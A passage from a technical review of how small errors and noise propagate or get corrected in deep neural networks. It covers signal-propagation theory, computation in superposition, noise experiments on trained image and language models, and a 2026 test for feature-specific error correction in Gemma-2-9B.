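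Transformers behave similarly. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) analyses the usual design, in which each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text or picture separately. At initialisation, attention is roughly a plain average over all positions. Independent errors at many positions average out, so to a first approximation attention leaves the squared error unchanged. The feed-forward layer multiplies the squared error by 1 + σ²/(2q), where σ² depends on the size of the layer's weights and q is the average squared activation in the stream. Since q grows in proportion to depth, this factor approaches 1, and the squared error grows as depth to a power ζ.

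The exponent ζ cannot exceed 1, and it is about 0.67 for a common vision transformer with standard initial weights. The squared activations grow in proportion to depth, so an error from an early block slowly shrinks relative to the stream. If every block also adds an independent error of constant size, the total error relative to the stream levels off.

In the untrained copies of Qwen3-32B that Chen and colleagues tested, the relative error kept rising. One possible reason is that quantised weights are the same at every position, so the errors they cause can be similar from one word to the next, and attention does not average them away.

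Alekseev also replaced normalisation with functions shaped like tanh, as some recent designs do. The squared error then grows as e^√(b/λ) over b blocks. Here λ is a constant set by the weights and is not the Lyapunov exponent. Quadrupling the depth squares this growth factor, whereas it would multiply a power-law growth factor by a constant. In vision transformers with 128 blocks, the predicted growth was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured growth in the middle and late blocks. The tanh-like networks trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train, while the normalised networks were stable at every depth tested.

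Averaging over positions has the same drawback as an ordered network, because it removes real differences as well as errors. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates when this happens. If the weights that control attention are initially small, every word attends equally to all the others, and the words' vectors converge. If the weights are initially too large, each word attends to a few arbitrary words and training becomes unstable. Strong residual connections prevent the convergence, and deeper networks need stronger ones. A 60-layer language model failed to train when it started in either of these two regimes.

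Some evidence suggests that trained models stay near the boundary too. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports Lyapunov exponents close to zero for models that apply attention repeatedly and normalise their activations. The successful models had a largest exponent of about 0.1, so a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step, or about 25 over 32 steps.

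### Noise in every layer

So far, the error has entered only once, and the layers after it have been computed exactly. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon et al., 2018) studies networks with random noise added to the activations of every layer, which is closer to what rounding does.

If the noise is additive, with mean square μ₂, the length map for ReLU with weight variance 2/n becomes

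q(l) = q(l−1) + 2μ₂

The squared noise grows in proportion to depth, as it does when independent errors add up at a gain of 1, so it does not compound in the sense used here. For noise of 1% per layer, the equation gives 7.1% after 50 layers, the same as the baseline in the earlier table. Pretorius and colleagues call this growth an explosion because q never settles and no choice of weights restores a stable signal. Smaller weights would stop the growth, but they would also shrink the signal until only noise was left. In tanh networks the growth stops because tanh limits the size of the activations, and q settles at a slightly higher value.

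Multiplicative noise multiplies each activation by a random factor with mean 1 and mean square μ₂. Floating-point rounding resembles this, because its error is proportional to the number it rounds. The length map is now q(l) = μ₂q(l−1), so q grows exponentially with depth. This growth hardly matters for small errors. With 1% noise, μ₂ is 1.0001 and q rises by only 0.5% over 50 layers. Dropout, a training technique that deletes activations at random and scales up the rest, introduces much larger errors. When it deletes 40% of activations, μ₂ is 1.67, and the activations would grow about 3,500-fold over 32 layers. Pretorius and colleagues prevent this by reducing the weight variance to 2/(μ₂n), which keeps q constant.

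Keeping the length constant does not preserve the information in the activations. Schoenholz and colleagues had already shown that any amount of dropout removes the critical point, because two copies of the same input with different deletions no longer stay identical. With the corrected weights, the correlation map of Pretorius and colleagues takes every pair of noisy runs to the same correlation, whether they started from the same input or from different ones. Their formulas give these values:

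| Noise in each layer | Final correlation of any two runs | Depth scale ξ | Six depth scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rescaling of each activation by about 1% | 0.995 | 31 layers | 190 layers |
| Dropout of 10% | 0.63 | 2.3 layers | 14 layers |
| Dropout of 50% | 0.22 | 0.8 layers | 5 layers |

With 1% noise, two runs of the same input end up differing by about 10% of their length, and never by more. But runs of two different inputs also end up 10% apart, so the final layer can't be used to tell which input the network received. When Pretorius and colleagues trained networks with dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10, those deeper than about six depth scales performed poorly on new images. They found the formula for ξ least accurate at very low noise, so the first row is only a rough guide.

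### Exponential growth in a trained image network

In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) sent a curve of inputs, such as an arc joining two photographs, through a random network and measured its length after each layer. A curve consists of many small steps, each a small perturbation, so the change in its length reflects the gain. They proved that the expected length grows at least as fast as (cσ_w)^d, where c is a constant and d is the depth. A perturbation at any layer should therefore grow exponentially in the number of layers that remain.

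For ReLU networks, this is consistent with the mean-field result because the theorem does not specify the constant that determines whether the curve grows or shrinks. In wide ReLU networks the gain is σ_w/√2, so the curve grows only if σ_w² is above 2. Similarly, Raghu and colleagues found that the curve did not grow exponentially before training in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 initialised at σ_w² = 2.

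After training, which had enlarged the weights in every layer, the curve did grow exponentially with depth, except at a few layers that merge or discard activations. The researchers then added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a trained CIFAR-10 network. Noise of magnitude 0.25 in the first layer cut accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same noise in the fifth layer cut it by about 2. If the gain were 1, an error from the first layer would be no larger at the output than an equal error from the fifth, so this is evidence against the idea that χ stays at 1 once training begins.

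The paper's noise experiment is weaker evidence about how fast errors grow. The noise was added to the weights, and the error this causes in the activations depends on the number and size of a layer's inputs, which vary across the network. Accuracy is also a poor measure of error size, since it barely moves until errors are large enough to change the answer and cannot fall much below chance. The paper's networks were small convolutional ones, and the curve growth was measured in networks without the normalisation that modern language models use. In the trained Qwen3-32B, layers tended to counteract errors from earlier layers.

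Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation shortened the curves in a trained network, whereas Labatie found that it made sensitivity explode in randomly initialised networks. The two studies used different measures. Dividing all activations by the same number shortens a curve but leaves the ratio of noise to signal unchanged, so a shorter curve does not necessarily mean that the network has become less sensitive in Labatie's sense.

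### Most draws of the weights

χ is calculated by averaging over all the weights a network could be initialised with. In wide layers almost every draw is close to this average, so the calculation is reliable for a newly initialised network, though exceptions exist. Suppose all 32 weight matrices have a largest stretch of 2√2, and in each of them the most stretched direction has only positive components and maps to itself. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an error in that direction can grow by the full factor of 2^48. Looking only at the largest stretch of each matrix would not distinguish this network from a typical random one. The chance of drawing such a network at random is negligible, but training adjusts all the layers together to fit the same data, which can align them. In the CIFAR-10 network, training also moved the gain away from 1.

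Finding how much a particular trained network amplifies a perturbation requires examining its actual weights. The gain is easy to measure at chosen inputs, but those measurements don't establish the gain at other inputs. Dirksen and colleagues note that computing the largest sensitivity over all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

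## Layers that remove error: computing with more features than neurons

Random networks that shrink errors also shrink the real differences between inputs. To remove errors and keep the information, a layer has to treat the two differently. The principle for doing this dates from the early years of electronic computers.

### Restoring a signal

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann explained how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His scheme replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same value, 0 or 1. After every computation, a restoring stage reduces errors in the bundle using many simple parts, each of which takes three randomly chosen wires and outputs the value that at least two of them carry.

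If a share a of the wires is wrong, a majority vote of three wires is wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³. One stage of voting cuts the share of wrong wires from 10% to 2.8%, and a second cuts it to 0.2%. If the restoring parts themselves fail 1% of the time, the share settles at about 1%, however many stages follow. Without restoration, 100 stages that each flip 1% of the wires would leave 43% of them wrong, which is barely better than chance. The calculation assumes independent faults, and restoration stops working if the parts fail more than one time in six.

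A linear layer, which only computes weighted sums, cannot restore a signal like this. If it halves an error of 0.1, it also halves the gap between 0 and 1, so the error is still a tenth of the gap. It can remove errors in directions that carry no information, or reduce error by averaging several copies of the same value. Both methods need spare dimensions, and a network with more features than dimensions usually has none.

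A threshold does not have this limitation, because it is flat near the correct values and steep only between them. If it outputs 0 for anything below 1/3 and 1 for anything above 2/3, it removes the error of 0.1 and keeps the full gap between 0 and 1.

### Features in superposition

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses such thresholds to design networks that compute with more features than neurons. In its model, each of m features is either present (1) or absent (0) and has its own direction in a space of d dimensions, where d is smaller than m. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the present features. At most s features are present for any input, and s is much smaller than d.

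To read a feature, the next layer can take a weighted sum of the activations, using the feature's own direction as the weights. The result is the feature's value plus interference, which is the sum of its direction's overlaps with those of the other present features. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each overlap is typically 1/64, so 16 present features cause interference of about √16/64, or 1/16, which leaves 0 and 1 easy to tell apart. If 4,096 features were present, the interference would be about as large as the signal, which is why the model needs sparse features.

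In the paper, a feature is ε-linearly represented if one fixed set of weights recovers its value with an error below ε on every input. This definition is demanding because ε must exceed even the largest interference. Among a million absent features, the largest interference in the example would be about 0.3, five times the typical value. A more common definition requires only that some threshold separates the inputs with the feature from those without it, however narrowly. Hänni and colleagues show that this is too weak for computation, because two features can meet it even if no further layer can make their combination readable.

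### Computing every pair at once

The main example is a circuit called the universal AND. For each pair of features, it outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, which adds the two features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

The compressed design shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, the design averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both. If both are present, each of these neurons outputs 1, or more if it also connects to a third present feature. If only A is present, each outputs 0 unless it connects to another present feature.

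All the errors come from neurons that happen to connect to some other present feature. A neuron connects to a given feature with probability log²m/√d, where d is the layer's width, so only a small fraction of the averaged neurons is affected. For a fixed number of present features, this fraction and the error both fall roughly as 1/√d. Theorem 1 of the paper therefore gives a width of about 1/ε², times a power of log m, for an error of ε, if each input feature has its own input neuron.

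The width in the proof sketch is log⁸m/ε², and the logarithms make it large. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and ε = 0.1, the shared design needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 400,000 features. A more careful proof might lower this threshold considerably, but the theorems describe how the width grows and give little information about networks of a particular size.

Theorem 2 covers inputs that are themselves in superposition. The layer reads every feature and then applies the same weights as before. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both. The theorem gives a width of about √m/ε², while the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3). A rough estimate supports the larger figure for this design. Each neuron adds up about m/√d readings, each off by about 1/√d in a random direction, so its total error is about √m/d^(3/4). This error is small only if d is well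 above m^(2/3). A different design can be narrower, because a corollary in the paper allows m to be any fixed power of d if the weights are dense and random.

Theorem 3 is about such random weights. Each input feature again has its own input neuron, all weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and there are no biases. A width of about 1/ε² is again enough to read off every AND. The read-off for the AND of features A and B adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

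To see why this works, suppose the weights have standard deviation 1 and at most two features are present. If A and B are both present, neurons whose weights for A and B have matching signs output 0.80 on average, and the others output 0.33. If only one of them is present, both groups average 0.40. All these ANDs can be read from the random network, although nothing in it uses them. Hänni and colleagues therefore point out that being able to read a concept from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

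### Correcting errors between layers

One AND layer leaves a small error in every output. If the next AND layer takes these outputs as inputs, the error may grow, and over many layers it may grow exponentially. Computing the whole circuit in a single layer avoids this, but the width of that layer then grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit. Hänni and colleagues instead insert an error-correction layer after each AND layer.

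An error-correction layer reads all m features, each with an error of up to ε. It writes each feature to about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each. If the feature values were exact, each neuron would hold a small whole number, the sum of the signs of the present features that connect to it. The layer therefore rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. If the total error in a neuron is below 1/3, the rounding removes it completely.

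For fixed s, each neuron receives about m/√d features, whose errors have random signs and partly cancel. By the square-root law, the total error is about ε√m/d^(1/4). The threshold removes this error if it is below 1/3, so ε must stay below roughly d^(1/4)/√m.

The neurons now hold exact whole numbers, so the old error is gone. Reading a feature from them still gives a small error of about √(s/d), because the features' new directions overlap. This error depends only on the new directions, not on earlier layers. A further, rare error occurs when three or more present features share a neuron and their sum falls outside the staircase.

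The d^1.5 in the paper's main result comes from these two quantities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a layer with 4,096 neurons leaves a reading error of about 1/64. With 65,536 features, it can correct errors up to about 1/32, so the AND layer in between may double the error. With 262,144 features, which is 4,096^1.5, the limit is also 1/64, so the AND layer cannot increase the error at all. The number of features must therefore stay below d^1.5 by some logarithmic factor.

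A network of width d can emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5 by alternating AND layers and correction layers. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width, and the network is twice as deep as the circuit. This works because the probability of failure in each layer falls faster than any power of the width, so the total over all layers remains negligible. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are present at every stage of the circuit.

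Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features need not be binary or sparse. They mention activation plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, as weak evidence that trained networks correct errors too.

### Random weights do not correct errors

Correction layers contain random choices, which makes it easy to confuse them with randomly initialised ones. The table separates the results.

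| Result | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems 1 and 2, one AND layer | Built for the task | Below ε |
| Theorem 3, one AND layer with exact inputs | Random | Below ε |
| Theorem 14, one AND layer with inexact inputs | Random | Limit is at least about √s times the input error |
| Theorem 21, correction layer | Built around the existing features | Input error removed, new error of about √(s/d) |

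Theorem 14, in the appendix, is the closest the paper comes to error correction with random weights. It shows that a random layer can compute ANDs from inputs in superposition, but its upper bound on the output error is never below the input error. If 16 features are present at every layer, the bound grows fourfold per layer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the layer removes error, though it doesn't prove that the error grows, since the bound may be loose.

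In the correction layer, only the assignment of features to neurons is random. The weights also contain the read-offs of the previous layer's features. A randomly initialised layer has neither these read-offs nor the staircase. The paper therefore has no error-correction result for random weights, which matters when reading later work that cites it, including that of Gross and colleagues. When errors stay small in a random network, they do so because of cancellation and a moderate gain, not correction.

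### Exact removal and a limit on the number of features

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different design and prove a limit on what any design could achieve. They consider networks that compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

The design gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network sends both inputs of the AND to this channel, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Different channels overlap slightly, which causes interference. The next step averages over each channel, which weakens the interference, and writes the results to a new random set of neurons. With about √m′ log m′ neurons, the remaining noise is small enough for a few more thresholding steps to remove it exactly. The next layer therefore receives no error, so the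 network can be as deep as desired.

The lower bound comes from counting. Different lists of m′ ANDs require different weights, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must hold about m′ log m′ bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and each layer has n² weights, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Letting the network make mistakes on some inputs does not change this bound much. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many.

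For a million outputs, √m′ is 1,000, while the m^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues is 10,000. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, which at this size can matter as much as the difference between them. The number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's design also grows by a factor of about v2^v log m when v features are present at once. For 20 features, v2^v alone is about 21 million. Adler and others later found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. This supports the channels as a description of trained networks, but it is not evidence that such networks remove noise exactly.

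### Combining whole networks

In both designs every value is 0 or 1, so there is a correct value to round to. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) tried to extend the idea to arbitrary computations. They combined many small networks into one large one, assuming that only a few of the small networks are in use for any input. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large residual stream, and many neurons in the large network share the work of each neuron in a small one. The number of small networks that fit is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons.

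The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. Their subspaces overlap, so each network also reads a little of what the others have written. They also share neurons, which sometimes receive conflicting inputs, but averaging over all the neurons that do the same job makes this error negligible in a wide network. The overlap between subspaces therefore sets the limit on how many small networks fit.

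This construction has no rounding step. It assumes that the small networks can tolerate some noise and aims to keep the interference below that level. A reader who redid the calculation agreed with the noise estimate for one layer but found that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. An estimate for one layer is therefore not enough when no later step removes the error. The reader added that a different way of embedding the small networks, which Bushnaq had suggested, seemed to work. According to an August 2025 notice on the post, some of the mathematics was wrong, but this had little effect on the main conclusions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected version.

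### A tiny average error and frequent failures

A threshold removes small errors but turns large ones into wrong outputs, so its reliability depends on the rare large errors. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*), Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed to limit these errors. In their model, each of m features has a random direction, and k of them are present. A separate threshold unit for each pair of features adds their two readings. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so 1.5 is the natural threshold, though a slightly higher one works better.

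The number of dimensions depends on what "reliable" means. If m is very much larger than k, the requirements are:

| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The share of wrong outputs tends to zero | Much more than k | Much more than k |
| All outputs are correct for almost every random input | 8k log m | 2k log m |
| The average number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k log m | 4k log m |
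| All outputs are correct for every possible input | About k² log m, up to a constant | Not known |

The first requirement is so weak that it does not depend on the number of features. In simulations with 1,024 present features out of about a trillion, and 273,387 dimensions, at least one output was wrong in 85% of cases, yet the average share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²². The average is this low because both features are absent in nearly all of the roughly 6 × 10²³ pairs, and a wrong output is extremely unlikely for those pairs.

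The failures come from pairs in which only one feature is present. Interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.06, but the largest reading among a trillion absent features is about 0.43, and the largest among the 1,024 present features is about 1.19. These add up to 1.62, almost exactly the threshold in this simulation, so a slightly unluckier draw produces a wrong output.

Wrong outputs also tend to occur together. If one absent feature has an unusually large reading, it can cause errors in its pairs with many present features at once. The average number of errors then depends on a few very bad cases that a test may miss. With 369,072 dimensions, 97.3% of 4,096 simulated cases had no error, and the average number of errors was 0.06, while the exact average was 0.33.

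Thresholds make it easier to extend such a calculation to many layers. As long as every unit so far has given the right answer, the stored vector is exact, so the first mistake in a computation must occur on exact inputs. The probability of any mistake is then at most the sum of the units' individual failure probabilities on exact inputs. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of units. The width also grows in proportion to the number of stored features present, which can rise quickly. If 1,024 features are present, so are 523,776 of their pairwise ANDs, and a later layer that needs all of them requires a much wider vector. Hänni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that few features are present at every stage.

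Unlike the faults in von Neumann's scheme, these errors come from fixed directions that all the units share. Running the same layer three times on the same input and taking a majority vote would therefore give the same wrong answer.

### Inputs chosen to cause an error

Every row of the table except the last assumes that the input is independent of the features' directions. Someone who knows the directions can pick one pair and activate the features that interfere with it most. The interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k. With a threshold of 1.5 and a width of about k log m, such a harmful input almost certainly exists, even if the layer is correct on almost every random input.

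The k² in the last row comes from counting the possible inputs. There are up to about m^k inputs, and the probability of an error on any one falls exponentially with d/k. For the layer to be correct on all of them, d/k must be at least about k log m, so d must be at least about k² log m. If the number of present features is a fixed s, there are at most m^s inputs, and Hänni and colleagues can show that some choice of weights works for all of them. The difference between random and chosen inputs becomes large only when many features are present.

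Changing the stored vector directly is even easier. In the example with 273,387 dimensions, the vector has a length of about 32. A pair with one present feature and no interference has a sum of 1. An error of length 0.44 in the direction of that pair's weights raises the sum to the threshold of 1.62, while an error of the same length in a random direction would typically change it by about 0.001.

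## How trained networks respond to noise

Theorists designed the correction layers in the previous section by hand. To find out whether training produces anything similar, researchers add noise to a trained network's activations and measure how much remains in later layers.

### Noise that fades in an image network

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) describes an early noise experiment on VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The researchers added random noise, scaled to 10% of the input's length, to the input of one layer, and repeated this for other layers. Wherever they added the noise, the error relative to the activations fell rapidly over the following layers.

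A layer can shrink random noise relative to the signal because it multiplies the noise by its typical gain but the signal by the gain in the signal's own direction. Suppose a layer doubles activations along 4 of its 100 directions and halves them along the other 96. Its typical gain is 0.63. A signal along the four strong directions doubles, so the relative error falls to 0.63/2, or about a third, of its previous value. Arora and colleagues measure this advantage with the layer cushion, which is proportional to the signal's gain divided by the typical gain. In a random matrix the two gains are about equal. Training raised the cushion considerably, especially from the eighth layer onwards.

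The cushion also depends on the data. The researchers trained two copies of another image network, AlexNet, one with the correct labels and one with shuffled labels. Both learned their training images perfectly, but the copy with shuffled labels had smaller cushions.

This kind of damping is weaker than error correction, because an error that lies along the strong directions grows as much as the signal does. Noise can also shrink relative to the activations while its absolute length increases. This may be why Raghu and colleagues, who measured absolute distances between inputs in trained networks, found exponential growth instead.

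Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks work on new images. Earlier bounds multiplied together the largest factor by which each layer could stretch its input, and even the best came to about 10^15, far more than a simple count of the weights would give. The researchers instead used the cushions to show that a much smaller network could replace the original, which gave a bound many orders of magnitude lower. However, they measured the cushions only on training images, so their guarantee covers only the smaller network. It would extend to the original only if the cushions were also large on all other images.

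### Noise in every neuron

Analogue chips add noise in every neuron. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, calculated how this noise builds up. They began with a network whose weights all equal 1/n, so that each neuron receives the plain average of the n neurons before it. If S(l) is the variance of the noise in layer l, and the noise that each layer adds is small enough to ignore, then

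S(l) = f′(h)² S(l−1)

where f′(h) is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's input h. The noise cannot accumulate if this slope never exceeds 1. In simulations with 12 layers, an S-shaped function with a maximum slope of 1 kept the variance almost constant. With a maximum slope of 1.5, the variance grew quickly at first and then levelled off, because the function is flat at both ends.

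The condition is this simple only because each neuron's weights add up to 1. For trained weights, the factor becomes nη times the average of f′², where η is the average squared weight. This is the χ of signal propagation theory, calculated from the trained weights. If nη is large, noise can accumulate even when the slope is below 1.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it is correlated across neurons. A change in a chip's supply voltage can shift all the neurons in a layer together, while other disturbances affect each neuron independently. A plain average over 200 neurons divides the variance of independent noise by 200 but leaves a common shift unchanged. Trained weights multiply a common shift by their sum, so it largely cancels if positive and negative weights balance. This balance does not cancel independent noise, because the variance depends on the sum of the squared weights,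 which has no negative terms.

Semenova and colleagues' formulas closely predicted the signal-to-noise ratio in three trained networks. One recognised digits, one recognised clothing and another predicted a chaotic time series. These networks had only two hidden layers, so they are a weak test of how noise affects deeper networks.

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, added noise to one hidden layer at a time in digit-recognition networks with up to three hidden layers. Accuracy fell more when the noise entered at an earlier layer. They attribute this to nη being well above 1 in every layer. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, nη was between 13 and 24 for the layers after the noise, so each of those layers would multiply the variance.

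This explanation leaves out the slope of the activation function. The networks used a sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, so its square is at most 1/16. When the squared slope is included, the two factors between the first and third hidden layers are at most 0.83 and 1.06. Noise added in the first hidden layer should then have no more variance when it reaches the third than noise added directly in the third. In a wider network with 350, 250 and 200 neurons, it should have less than a fifth as much. Yet early noise did more harm in both networks.

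The formula probably fails because it treats the errors in different neurons as independent, but neurons with the same inputs have correlated errors. Large noise also shifts a neuron's average output because the sigmoid is curved, and this shift does not average out.

Accuracy was much higher when the researchers added the noise before the sigmoid instead of after it, because the sigmoid then shrinks the noise at least fourfold. With additive noise before the sigmoid, the earliest layer was no longer always the most vulnerable. Wider networks were more tolerant in both cases because they average over more neurons.

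These results do not directly contradict the fading noise in VGG-19, because Maksimov and colleagues measured accuracy rather than relative error and used much larger noise. In their network with one hidden layer, accuracy began to fall only when the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.14, on outputs between 0 and 1.

### Random directions and the worst direction

Networks that tolerate random noise can still misclassify adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard explain in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) how the same network can have both properties.

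Suppose an image consists of d numbers, and the boundary where the network changes its answer is flat and lies at a distance r from the image. The smallest change that reaches the boundary goes straight towards it and has length r. A random change of length t typically moves the image only about t/√d in that direction, so it needs a length of about r√d to reach the boundary. For the VGG networks in the paper, √d is about 400.

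Real boundaries are curved, so while the image moves sideways by r√d, a boundary with radius of curvature R can bend towards it by about dr²/(2R). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr, and the paper's theorem requires R to be at least 5dr for a single random direction. The researchers plotted slices of three networks' boundaries and found them almost flat except where two boundaries met. But the curvature they estimated met the theorem's condition only for a less demanding case, in which the change can be chosen from a set of directions.

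Within a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest change that alters a network's answer has a length of about r√(d/m), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest such change in any direction. With 1% of the dimensions, that is only 10 times the worst-case length r. Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each. For subspaces containing between 1% and 100% of the dimensions, the average measured length was at most 10% above the prediction. They also changed a network's answer by adding copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to an image, too faint for a viewer to see.

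*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including quantisation noise. The √d factor reduces the harm from approximation errors whose directions are unrelated to the weights, but a slight alignment removes much of this benefit. In 4,096 dimensions, a random error has a typical overlap of 1/64 with the most sensitive direction. If 1% of an error's squared length lies along that direction, the overlap is 1/10, and the error does about six times as much harm as a random one.

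### Errors left by sparse autoencoders

Such alignment occurs when researchers try to explain a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to a feature. The sum never matches the activation exactly, and the difference is the explanation's approximation error.

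In 2024 Gurnee compared the errors in sparse autoencoder reconstructions with random errors, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes and builds on the result. Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. The divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times as large as when the activation moved the same distance in a random direction. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so the reconstruction errors changed the predictions about as much as random errors 1.4 to 2.1 times as long.

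*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed this gap. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the study also compared the errors with random perturbations that had the same pattern of variation. Most of the gap disappeared with this matched noise. In layer 6, the reconstruction errors had almost the same effect as the noise, but the results varied considerably between layers.

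Sparse autoencoders may not make unusually harmful errors. Their errors seem to lie largely in the directions that the model uses, so noise spread evenly over all directions is too mild a comparison. A typical-case estimate that draws the error's direction at random would understate their harm for the same reason.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders also mostly make large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. If autoencoder reconstructions replace the activations in several layers, the errors may therefore be correlated across layers, and the square-root law would not apply to their sum.

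### Activation plateaus

In 2024, researchers added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2. The perturbations changed the output less when applied to real activations, which the model had computed from text, than when applied to random vectors. The researchers concluded that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and suggested error correction as a possible cause.

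Moving an activation towards another real activation also changed the output more than moving it in a random direction. This looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to features. The researchers who found this later became less confident in that interpretation, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which might explain much of the difference.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tried to build activations with plateaus by adding directions from a sparse autoencoder. Even when these sums imitated the statistics and geometry of real activations, they had no clear plateaus. Either the autoencoder's directions miss something the model uses, or a plateau requires more than a plausible combination of features.

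### A test for feature-specific error correction

A network that corrects interference must respond to its features while suppressing small mixtures of them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether language models do this.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, five-token text fragments. At layer 2, they rotated the last token's residual stream vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. For small angles it hardly moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median movement over 30 fragments exceeds a threshold. Since some directions have much stronger effects than others, the researchers set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the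 largest movement that the weaker one could produce.

They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two directions. Let u and v be the components of a perturbation along the two directions, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau on its own. The researchers fitted the points where the plateau breaks with the curve

u^p + v^p = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, and an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. As p approaches infinity, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold, and this factor approaches about 1.41.

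The error recursion predicts p = 2. It multiplies an error e by a Jacobian J, and the squared length of Je is a quadratic function of e, so all errors that produce the same response lie on an ellipse. An ellipse has no more axes than the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out every feature if there are more features than dimensions. A network that protects all its features in superposition must therefore have p above 2.

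The researchers had no certain list of features, so they tested three kinds of candidates:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 of these for concepts, natural languages and programming languages.
- Sparse-autoencoder directions are the ones most active on ordinary text.
- MELBO directions come from a search for perturbations that change later layers as much as possible.

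The first two controls were random directions and principal components (PCA), the directions in which activations vary most. The third was the average of the differences between randomly paired texts. These differences vary in the same way as real activations but share no concept, so this control addresses the problem that weakened the earlier work on GPT-2.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p, with 95% interval | Median p |
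|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

All three kinds of candidates have means above 2, though the interval for MELBO almost reaches 2. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered p from 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B and one each from the Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. Across these models and many changes to the layers, thresholds and measures, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

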